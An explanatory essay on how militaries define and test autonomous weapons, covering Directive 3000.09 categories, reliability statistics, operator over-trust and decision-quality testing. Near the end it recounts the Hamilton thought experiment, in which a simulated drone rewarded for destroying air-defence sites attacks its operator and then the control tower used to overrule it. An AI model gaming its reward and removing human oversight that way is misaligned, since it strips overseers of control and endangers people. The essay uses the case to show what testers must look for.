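# Over-trust in autonomous weapons: how militaries test systems that choose their own course of action

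## What autonomous weapons are, and what it means to test and to trust one

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has switched it on, can pick out and attack a target without further human action. The US Navy has had one since 1980, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In some newer designs, a commander sets a goal and the software works out how to reach it. When armies test an ordinary weapon before issuing it, they mainly need to find out whether it does what its designers built it to do. With a weapon that chooses its own course of action, testers also have to judge whether that course was sound, and whether the people supervising the weapon will come to rely on it in conditions where it has not proved reliable.

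Much of the official vocabulary is American. The Pentagon issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, which Horowitz (2025) describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* as the world's first. Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy in 2023, so he writes as one of its defenders.

### The Pentagon's definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, categorizes weapons by who selects the target. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

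An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy is a long-standing example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its seeker picks up a radar's emissions, then dives on the radar. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, and the Harpy selects the particular radar.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a navy gun that a person normally controls directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, which engages them faster than any human could. Supervised weapons are still autonomous under the directive because they select their own targets, even though an operator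 can interrupt them.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most of today's guided missiles are semi-autonomous, including the AIM-120, which a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft and which then homes in by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot. The operator may select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as "any tank of this model".

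A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons, including the Phalanx, that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles. The document does not ban any type of weapon, and Horowitz says it intentionally omits the well-known phrase "human in the loop". It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch.

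### Why the definitions are in dispute

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, and the arguments so far concern the existing wording.

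One complaint about the usual definition is that it is too broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it covers ordinary equipment that has existed for decades as well as futuristic weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch have used versions of it, so a call to ban autonomous weapons may, read literally, be a call to ban the Phalanx. Another complaint concerns the verb "select" in the definition. Heather Roff, a researcher whose comments appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, asked whether it means anything more than "detect".

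In an older objection, Gubrud (2015) argued that the 2012 version's semi-autonomous category let weapons built to kill people go ahead without the extra certification. The 2023 version keeps that exemption. Horowitz replies that every weapon in either category must go through the same testing, and the wording supports him. But Gubrud's objection still holds, because the label determines whether senior officials have to review the weapon at all.

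The hardest cases lie on the boundary. In an example from Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones, if they now hunt the tanks down one at a time, are attacking the group that the operator selected or selecting their own targets. He also finds no formal definition of "appropriate" human judgement. In 2016, American diplomats at the United Nations defended that vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates.

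Tan also asks how the definitions would classify software that plans an operation and proposes courses of action to a commander. The definitions cover who picks the target but not who decides how to reach it, a gap that matters for weapons that plan their own way to a goal. An armed vehicle that plans its own route but fires only at targets an operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its routes are bad.

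### What a weapons tester does

Testers work from requirements, which are statements of what the weapon must do. "Travel 60 kilometres on one charge" is a good requirement because a tester can check it in an afternoon. Nobody can test "Behave sensibly near civilians" until someone defines "sensibly". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, puts requirements at the top of its list of difficulties. It says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, subjective, or impossible to test. Pentagon policy is to involve testers while the requirements are still being drafted, but the guidebook acknowledges that testers on traditional programmes have often had little part in the drafting.

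Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging that evidence against the system's purpose. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical requirements. Operational testing checks whether typical military users can accomplish missions with it under realistic conditions. A radio can pass every developmental test and still fail operational testing because soldiers wearing gloves cannot work the buttons.

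Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The results can differ when the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification requires a vehicle to arrive as quickly as possible but the troops need it to arrive unseen, a vehicle that speeds down the main road passes verification but fails validation.

A tester can measure an AI component without learning much about the weapon around it. For example, engineers can establish an image classifier's error rate without any particular mission in mind. The Department of Defense guidebook treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, so testers have to judge an autonomous system by how well it does that task in a mission, with its hardware, software and human users together. According to the guidebook, removing continuous human control also moves responsibility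 for safety from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester.

Testers most want to rule out an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, to include jamming, decoys, faulty interaction between human and machine, and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. It cautions that the aim of minimising failure is not a weapon that never fires, but one that does its job with the probability and consequences of unintended engagements reduced to an acceptable level.

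Testers report what the system did, under which conditions, and what risk remains. Others decide whether that risk is acceptable and whether to field the weapon, which means making it available for real operations. For an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review, the decision belongs to two under secretaries of defense, one for policy and one for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must confirm, among other things, that testing has covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. With a waiver, a weapon could be sent to a war in winter even if the test report accurately states that nobody knows how it behaves in snow.

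### A vehicle that picks its own route

Suppose an army has an armed, uncrewed ground vehicle. An operator some kilometres behind the front tells it to take the best route to a hill above a crossroads and engage any enemy armoured vehicles it finds there. The planned route appears on the operator's screen, and the operator can reject it or stop the vehicle at any point. In the directive's terms, this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The exemption for defensive systems does not cover it because its job is to attack.

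The example is imaginary but plausible. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, US Army guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028. Horowitz, who is not sceptical of autonomous weapons, thinks an autonomous tank is probably among the hardest of them to build and test, because it could meet such varied circumstances and targets. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see such a weapon working well. Open sea and open sky are cleaner in this sense than a crossroads beside a village.

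The same vehicle could instead follow a fixed route that a planner has drawn on a map. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to judge whether autonomous spacecraft are ready for use, quotes NASA definitions that distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation is operation by "a pre-planned set of instructions", while autonomy is a system's capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. The fixed-route vehicle is automated, and testing it is laborious but straightforward. Testers drive the route in mud and in the dark, and check that the vehicle keeps to the line and halts at obstacles. Judging whether the route is a good one is the planner's job. If shelling has brought down a bridge on the way, the vehicle stops at the gap, and the operator can see that something has gone wrong.

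The route-choosing vehicle finds another way round, as it was bought to do. That route may be a dry riverbed that floods after rain in the hills, or a lane through the village, where families are sheltering from the same shelling. The vehicle may well still reach the hill with its motor, sensors and radio all working.

Reliability, the usual measure of a weapon's soundness, is hard to apply here. It is the probability that a system performs its required function without failure, for a stated time, under stated conditions. A reliability of 0.95 over a ten-hour mission means that about 95 in 100 such missions should finish without a failure. The White House memorandum's definition leaves out probability and time, but both definitions depend on the required function and the conditions. If the required function is reaching the hill, the drive through the village counts as a success. To catch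 the problem, somebody must judge the decision itself, based on what the vehicle's sensors and maps could have shown at the time. The memorandum uses a separate term, robustness, for maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the system's intended use. A vehicle that is highly reliable on the test range could still lack robustness and perform badly when the riverbed floods.

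So the vehicle may choose badly in a situation that nobody tested, and there will be many of these. Ten forks in the road, with two ways to go at each, make 1,024 routes, and differences in the weather, the enemy's positions or the location of civilians multiply that number. Testers can drive a small fraction of these and simulate many more. For the rest, they rely on the software to perform as well as it did in tests. For "black box" software, whose inner workings testers cannot follow, the Department of Defense guidebook warns of unknown performance in untested scenarios.

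### Trust, reliance and the operator who stops checking

The operator's veto is supposed to stop the bad route. Whether it does depends partly on how much the operator trusts the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues quote the standard definition of trust, which comes from a 2004 review of trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An operator who could foresee exactly what the vehicle would do, or who had nothing to lose if it went wrong, would not need to trust it.

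Trust is a person's attitude, and reliance is what the person does, such as approving a route without looking at it. Trust influences reliance, but one can occur without the other. Hobbs and colleagues report that operators under a very heavy workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even when they do not trust it. For example, an operator with six vehicles to watch may approve every route while doubting all of them. A tester might detect this reliance from a record of what the operator clicked, but not from a questionnaire about trust. Trustworthiness is the machine's real competence at its task, given how much authority it has and what its actions could lead to.

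Over-trust is trusting a system beyond what it can do in the current conditions. It leads to misuse, where people rely on automation in situations that do not suit it, often without noticing that conditions are no longer those its designers assumed. The opposite error, under-trust, leads to disuse. Pilots have switched off critical warning systems because of frequent false alarms, and an operator who redraws an autonomous vehicle's every route by hand gets no benefit from its ability to plan them. Armies want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in each kind of situation.

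Suppose trials had shown that the vehicle picks a sensible route 98 times in 100 across open country in daylight, and 70 times in 100 through a town under shelling. An operator with calibrated trust would approve most open-country routes at a glance and study every town route closely, while an over-trusting operator would only glance at both. The two operators might have the same overall confidence in the vehicle, so a single average trust score can hide the problem. Operators can calibrate their trust this way only if somebody has measured both success rates. In a situation that nobody has tested, they have only the vehicle's past record to go on.

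That record may mislead. According to the research that Hobbs and colleagues survey, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, but their trust drops quickly once they see it make an error. One pilot thought that pilots would probably turn a system off after a single mistake. This evidence comes from pilots and laboratory subjects, and weapon crews may differ, but it suggests that over-trust should end after a system's first bad choice.

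The cure works only if the operator can tell that the choice was bad. A false alarm in a cockpit is obvious within seconds. But a vehicle that crosses a minefield and happens to miss every mine arrives on the hill looking just like one that took the safe road, so the operator counts another good run. After thirty such runs, studying the map before pressing "approve" feels like a waste of time, and on most days it would be. The operator has a veto in case the vehicle meets something outside its testing, but by then may have lost the habit of using it.

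## The case for extending ordinary reliability testing

On one view, militaries can measure how often an autonomous weapon chooses well by counting failures, as they have long done for fuses, engines and missiles. A vehicle that picks a bad route has failed, just like one that breaks an axle, and testers can count both. Because an autonomous weapon will meet a wider range of situations than a fuse does, they need to run more trials and choose them more carefully.

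The Pentagon has so far built on its existing methods. DTE&A's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from its developmental testing office, describes more than ten years of work to adapt test and evaluation to autonomy. The office sponsored a workshop in 2015 on what makes such systems hard to test, and others in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons and good practice. The department's centre of excellence for statistical test methods now leads the work. *Analyzing the Challenges and Obstacles to Developing and Fielding Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Lawson, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, repeats a list of difficulties from a 2016 report on the first workshop. The list includes writing requirements, finding test sites and staff, deciding whether testing was adequate, and testing after the military has accepted a system. Testers of ordinary weapons would recognise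 most of these difficulties.

### How testers demonstrate reliability

Testers first write down what counts as a failure. For the route-choosing vehicle, that might mean reaching the hill more than two hours late, crossing a marked minefield, or driving past occupied houses when a clear route was open. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines the reliability of planning software as the probability that the system can "successfully plan and execute a response" to each request before a deadline, so a perfect route found too late is a failure. The paper's method also allows for failures that result from how planning programs work, even when no bugs remain.

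Next, testers draw a sample of trials from the conditions in which troops will use the vehicle, run them, count the failures, and interpret the result.

Suppose the vehicle succeeds with probability R on each trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of succeeding n times in a row is Rⁿ. A vehicle with a reliability of 0.90 has an 81% chance of completing two trials without a failure, but only a 4.7% chance of completing 29. So if a vehicle completes 29 trials without failing, either its reliability is at least 0.90 or it had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Testers then say they have demonstrated a reliability of 0.90 with 95% confidence.

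To find the number of trials for any other target, testers choose a confidence level C and require the chance of a lucky pass to be no more than 1 − C. At the borderline, Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) = ln(1 − C), and dividing by ln(R) gives the formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers round the answer up to a whole number of trials.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Failure-free trials at 50% confidence | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
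|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is close to three divided by the failure rate, so demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. The confidence level matters almost as much. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock use the same formula and note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components. At that level, a claim of "demonstrated reliability 0.90" could be based on seven trials.

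The 95% means that a vehicle with a reliability below 0.90 would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this vehicle's reliability is at least 0.90.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it often rejects good equipment. A vehicle with a true reliability of 0.95, comfortably above the target, would fail the 29-trial test about 77% of the time. Engineers call the risk of rejecting a good vehicle the producer's risk, and the risk of passing a bad one the consumer's risk. Testers can reduce the producer's risk by running a longer test that allows some failures. For the same claim of 0.90 at 95% confidence, they can allow one failure in 46 trials or two in 61. The better vehicle would pass the 61-trial test about 41% of the time, compared with 23% for the 29-trial test. A programme that can run only 29 trials may reject a sound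 design or, more likely, come under pressure to explain away its one failure.

### Choosing the trials

Random trials reveal how often the vehicle fails, but they are an inefficient way to find out why. For that, testers use designed experiments, in which they vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose they want to know how darkness, wet ground and radio jamming affect the vehicle's choices. Trying every combination takes eight runs. The following plan takes four:

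| Run | Light | Ground | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | On |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Off |
| 3 | Day | Wet | Off |
| 4 | Night | Wet | On |

Two runs take place at night and two by day. Each pair includes one run on wet ground and one on dry, and one run with jamming and one without, so the effects of ground and jamming cancel out when testers compare the night average with the day average. Testers can use the same four runs to compare wet ground with dry, and jamming with no jamming, in the same way.

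The number of runs saved grows quickly as testers add conditions. Seven conditions with two settings each make 128 combinations, but a plan of this kind tests all seven conditions in eight runs. Any two settings of different conditions, such as night and wet ground, occur together in two of the eight. This is a good answer to the complaint that an autonomous vehicle faces too many situations to test. Testers do not have to try every combination if most of the vehicle's behaviour depends on a few conditions, alone or in pairs.

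With so few runs, testers may not be able to tell which condition caused a failure. If the vehicle goes wrong only when it is both dark and wet, run 4 fails and the other three succeed. Jamming was also on in run 4, so the results point to jamming as strongly as to darkness or wet ground. For seven conditions, sixteen runs are enough to separate the effect of each condition from the effects of pairs, though the effects of some pairs can't be separated from one another. Any plan this small can miss a fault that occurs only when four or five conditions coincide. Testers also learn little from a handful of passes and fails, so where possible they record a measurement, such as how close the vehicle came to the nearest house.

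A designed experiment does not directly estimate reliability in the field, because it deliberately includes a larger share of unusual conditions than the field would. In the earlier example, the vehicle chooses well 98% of the time in open country and 70% of the time in a shelled town. If testers split their trials evenly, it chooses well in 84% of them. Its reliability would be about 95% in a campaign where nine missions in ten cross open country, but about 76% in one where four in five go through towns. Testers can calculate the figure for a particular campaign only if planners tell them what mix of conditions to expect.

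### Fixing faults along the way

When a vehicle fails during testing, engineers usually look for the cause, fix it and continue testing. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the latest version's reliability. Without such a model, engineers would have to start a new series of trials after every repair.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system. After its 40th failure, when it had run for 6,380 units of time, the model's estimate of the average wait for the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. The system had become much more reliable, but the estimated wait had grown less than fourfold while total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold.

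Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, but most growth models assume that repairs work or that occasional setbacks average out. That assumption may be tolerable for a radio, but for a weapon, engineers would want a long run without failures after the last repair, and the same arithmetic applies to that run as to the zero-failure test.

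### The precedent of air-defence guns

Supporters of ordinary testing can point to autonomous weapons already in service. The US Navy had the Phalanx gun 35 years before the Pentagon office sponsored its first workshop on testing autonomy. The navy used the ordinary methods of the time to get whatever evidence it had when it put the gun on ships, so it is hard to argue that such methods can never justify fielding an autonomous weapon.

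Those methods suit the gun unusually well. Testers can send one target after another towards it and see whether it hits them, varying the targets' speed, height and direction and running the tests in different sea conditions. The gun selects little beyond which incoming object to shoot and when, and it usually operates over open water.

The Phalanx is a weaker precedent for a vehicle that plans its own route past a village. The record in air defence is also imperfect, since Patriot, a missile system with an automatic mode, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Still, anyone who thinks autonomy alone makes ordinary testing inadequate has to explain why the Phalanx is an exception. It is more plausible that ordinary testing works under certain conditions, which some autonomous weapons meet better than others.

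### What the count assumes

Reliability testing requires observers to recognise a failure. Everyone on the range can see when a gun misses its target. But if a vehicle drives into a minefield and happens not to set off a mine, observers can easily miss the failure. People may not even agree on what counts as a failure when a weapon chooses its own actions.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the vehicle completes 30 drives in five days, six each day, over the same ground in the same weather. If the drives are independent, 30 successes demonstrate a reliability of about 0.90 at 95% confidence. But if the drives on any one day were bound to succeed or fail together, the testers have only five independent trials, which demonstrate a reliability of only 0.55. Software trials can easily fail to be independent, because a program given the same inputs and starting state will normally do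 the same thing again. Repeating a successful run may show that the motor is sound, but it reveals very little about the planner.

Trial conditions must resemble those of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that testers can measure a program's reliability only in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and use a growth model to predict its reliability in another. But they report that testers have chosen representative cases in realistic industrial conditions, and that later use confirmed the predictions. Unlike industrial software, however, an autonomous weapon faces an enemy who is trying to create the conditions that the testers left out.

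Finally, troops must receive the same version of the weapon that was tested. A new sensor or a retrained image classifier may change how the vehicle chooses its route. Strictly speaking, testers must then restart the count of trials from zero, unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the tested behaviour. This is awkward for an army that wants to release new software every month, because at ten drives a day, demonstrating a reliability of 0.99 takes 30 days even if the vehicle never fails.

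### How small a failure rate testing can show

Suppose all these conditions hold. Testers still run out of time when the failure rate they need to demonstrate is very low.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, set out the problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They were concerned with software such as aircraft controls, where the usual requirement was a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Testers running one copy of a system that just met the strictest target, one in a billion over ten hours, would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait about 114 years.

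Growth models do not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. They fitted a trend and assumed, generously, that it would continue. On that trend, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after engineers had removed 23 bugs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug alone.

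Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 190 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour mission is 0.95, which may be good enough for many machines. But the chance of the system running for as long again as it already has is only 0.5, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

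Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than human drivers, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Safety also takes longer to measure in safer cars.

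Less famous figures from the same study support ordinary testing. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the fleet could show that it matches the human rate for reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million crash-free miles, or about a month. These are minimum figures, since real cars do crash. Measuring a crash rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 51 million miles and 2.3 years, which is expensive but possible.

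Weapons, too, have both common failures and rare ones. Suppose an army wants its vehicle to reach the hill in at least 90% of missions, and to attack something it should not in at most one mission in 10,000. Testers can demonstrate the first with 29 successful drives, but the second takes 29,956 drives without an unintended engagement, or more than eight years at ten drives a day. A programme could therefore finish its reliability testing on schedule with excellent results and still know almost nothing about the risk of an unintended engagement, the failure that people fear most.

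### Replies to the arithmetic

One reply is that armies do not need one-in-a-billion safety. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. A simple, cautious design is less likely to fail on its own, but protection from the enemy usually depends on advanced technology, so armies balance the risk of failure against the risk of enemy attack. If commanders can accept a wrong choice in one mission in a hundred, 299 failure-free trials are enough.

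This reply is persuasive for mission failures. For unintended engagements, it depends on how many an army will tolerate and how many weapons it fields. At a rate of one in a thousand, 50,000 missions would produce about 50 unintended engagements. Butler and Finelli saw the same choice for civil systems, between relaxing the requirement until experiments could check it and giving up on measuring it by experiment. They found neither option "very appealing". Relaxing the target at least requires somebody to say how many mistakes are acceptable.

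Testers can also count evidence from outside the trials, such as an engine's 20 years of service or a vehicle maker's good record. Engineers have long built trust this way, by keeping designs simple and changing them in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but find that such evidence adds limited confidence. If all n systems produced by a company's method have succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 6 in 7 after five successes. This calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. An engine's long service gives testers little reason to trust a new route planner.

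A strong enough prior belief can make up for any lack of test evidence, which makes it dangerous. In another of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but there is time to test it for only a thousand. To end up confident that the system meets the requirement, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. More than thirty years later, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should make of the fact that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are very improbable are so often wrong, though he added that he was not accusing anyone of wickedness.

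Redundancy looks like a more solid way of combining evidence, but Butler and Finelli explain why it is unsafe to calculate its reliability by assuming that programs fail independently. Three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could then measure each program separately and calculate a joint failure rate too low to observe. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. People tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so three separately written route planners might all mistake a dry riverbed for a road.

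Kalra and Paddock suggest several ways to supplement road testing, including simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. In a pilot study, a small number of vehicles go into real use while developers keep collecting data and regulators revise the rules as they learn. An army could do something similar by using the vehicle first in exercises and then on missions far from civilians. Each mission adds to the test data, though these missions provide little evidence of how the vehicle behaves near civilians.

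Accelerated testing suits planning software better than flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives ten inputs a second, demonstrating the one-in-a-billion target takes more than a million years, even at a tenth of a second per test input. If the system receives one input a day, it takes 1.32 years at the same testing speed. They thought this was of little use for the fast systems that concerned them. But a vehicle may choose a route only a few times a day, and a computer can run its planner through simulated missions one after another. At a tenth of a second each, the 29,956 missions in the earlier example would take 50 minutes instead of eight years.

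This is probably the best reason to think that familiar testing methods can be extended to weapons that choose their own course of action. It covers only the planner, not the rest of the vehicle, and it counts as evidence only if the simulated missions resemble real ones. Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to judge whether each answer was correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. If an experienced officer spent one minute on each route, checking them all would take about 500 hours, and a second officer might disagree about the lane through the village.

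## The case that choosing an action needs a different kind of test

When two officers disagree about the lane through the village, more trials will not settle the argument, because they agree on what the vehicle did and disagree about whether it should have done it. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres for the US government, have developed much of the case for testing such judgements directly. They want testers to assess decision quality, meaning how good a choice was given what the system could have known, separately from how the mission turned out. A vehicle that picks the quieter road and meets an ambush nobody could have foreseen may still have chosen well.

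Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that measures of mission success alone cannot show that a system's decisions are dependable, and that testers also need to see how the system reached them.

### A route chosen by arithmetic

Suppose the planner in the armed vehicle gives every possible route a cost and picks the cheapest:

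cost = minutes + 100 × exposure

Exposure is the planner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the enemy will attack the vehicle on the way. The designers chose the number 100, which makes one extra percentage point of exposure as bad as one extra minute on the road. Two routes lead to the hill:

| Route | Minutes | Exposure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.20 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| B | 55 | 0.05 | 55 + 5 = 60 |

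The routes tie, with a penalty of 60 each. If the estimate for route A rises by 0.01, A's penalty becomes 61 and the vehicle takes B. If it falls by 0.01, A's penalty becomes 59 and the vehicle takes A. The planner bases this estimate on maps, old sightings and sensor readings, and nobody could expect it to be right to one percentage point. So a small error in the estimate can decide which road the vehicle takes, even though every part is working as designed.

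The formula leaves out a lot when it treats the wrong road as only the equivalent of a minute worse. Route A might run past occupied houses that route B avoids, and a tester who watched the vehicle take B on Monday would have little reason to expect B again on Tuesday.

Changing the weight of 100 has a larger effect. With a weight of 50, route A scores 50 and route B scores 57.5. The vehicle picks the lower score, so it takes A, the faster, more dangerous road. With a weight of 200, A scores 80 and B scores 65, so it takes B, the slower, safer one. No trial can determine the correct weight, because it represents how much danger a commander will accept to save a minute. A commander trying to relieve a surrounded platoon would accept more than one running a routine patrol. A planner can therefore calculate correctly and still choose the wrong route for a commander who needs to move faster than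 its designers assumed.

### Ground that nobody marked as forbidden

Suppose the planner can also choose route C, which crosses the grounds of a hospital. This route takes 35 minutes, and its estimated exposure is only 0.05 because the enemy has avoided firing near the hospital. Its total is 40, well below the other two, so the planner chooses it. Everyone on the staff assumed that an armed vehicle would keep out of hospital grounds, so nobody wrote that rule into the specification. The planner therefore meets its specification even though it sends the vehicle through the hospital grounds.

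Engineers could add a penalty for hospital grounds, but with a 15-point penalty, route C would total 55 points and still have the lowest total. An outright ban works better, as long as the map shows the hospital. The ban would not protect a clinic that opened in a school yesterday, or a cemetery during a funeral.

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why ordinary weapons programmes rarely face this problem. Officials who certify a rifle as safe check that it will not explode in the firer's face and that it shoots where the soldier aims it. They do not check whether somebody could fire it at friendly troops, because armies deal with that risk by screening and training soldiers. With an autonomous weapon, designers have to build in many of the prohibitions that training and common sense used to supply, and testers have to find the ones the designers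 forgot.

Those prohibitions are also harder to test than abilities. A marksman can prove he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting one, but no demonstration can prove that a vehicle will never enter a hospital's grounds. Tate and Sparrow accept that officials ask only for reasonable confidence in such cases, but a programme would still need evidence that catastrophes nobody has yet identified are extremely rare.

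The best-known example of a missing prohibition is hypothetical. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts how the *Guardian* reported on 1 June 2023 that a drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's head of AI testing, had described a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites and attacked the operator who sometimes overruled it. When its instructions forbade attacking the operator, it destroyed the control tower the operator used to overrule it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment.

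The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. As a thought experiment, it has the same structure as route C. The score rewards one thing and omits something that everyone assumed, and a new rule closes only one gap. Wood argues that testers are there to find such behaviour, and that public outcry over every fault would encourage developers to hide faults. He adds that a drone that fired on its operator in testing would never pass the Pentagon's review. He is surely right, but testers would find the fault only if they thought to have the operator overrule the drone.

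### Which decisions are hard to test

Few at the institute would say that every machine decision needs a new kind of test. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) distinguish setting goals, including intermediate goals and limits on how to reach them, from interpreting the situation and from choosing the next action towards a goal. They consider the last of these the easiest to test. For example, testers can measure whether an autopilot holds the speed and height it is meant to hold. They say that testers have already dealt successfully with many such systems, though a system that handles a large task through moment-to-moment choices may need a very large number of trials.

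The case for a different kind of test applies mainly to systems that set intermediate goals or act on their own interpretation of the scene. The route-choosing vehicle does both, because it sets the intermediate goal of going by the riverbed and acts on its interpretation that the riverbed is dry.

Even then, a simple mechanism may need no new testing methods. Porter and colleagues use a definition that counts a pressure-triggered landmine as autonomous, because it determines whether something is a target. Engineers understand the trigger well enough to predict how it will respond to almost any person or vehicle, and they know it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A robot sentry that fires at approaching enemies has much the same task, but testers cannot predict its behaviour until they know how it recognises an enemy.

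Programmes do not always identify themselves as needing this extra scrutiny. According to Porter and colleagues, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office, asked weapons and equipment programmes to report whether they involved AI. None reported that they did, although the office itself counted several hundred. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that budgets or politics may have affected the answers.

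### The number of situations

Ten conditions with five settings each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten drives a day, trying them all would take nearly 2,700 years. A computer that simulated one mission every tenth of a second would finish in 11 days, so the number of combinations alone does not rule out exhaustive testing.

But a vehicle makes one choice after another, and each choice affects what the vehicle encounters next. Twenty choices with three options each produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. The same computer would take 11 years to test them under one set of conditions. If every sequence could occur under every combination of conditions, a thousand such computers would take about 108,000 years to test them all. Sparrow and colleagues call this rapid growth a state-space explosion.

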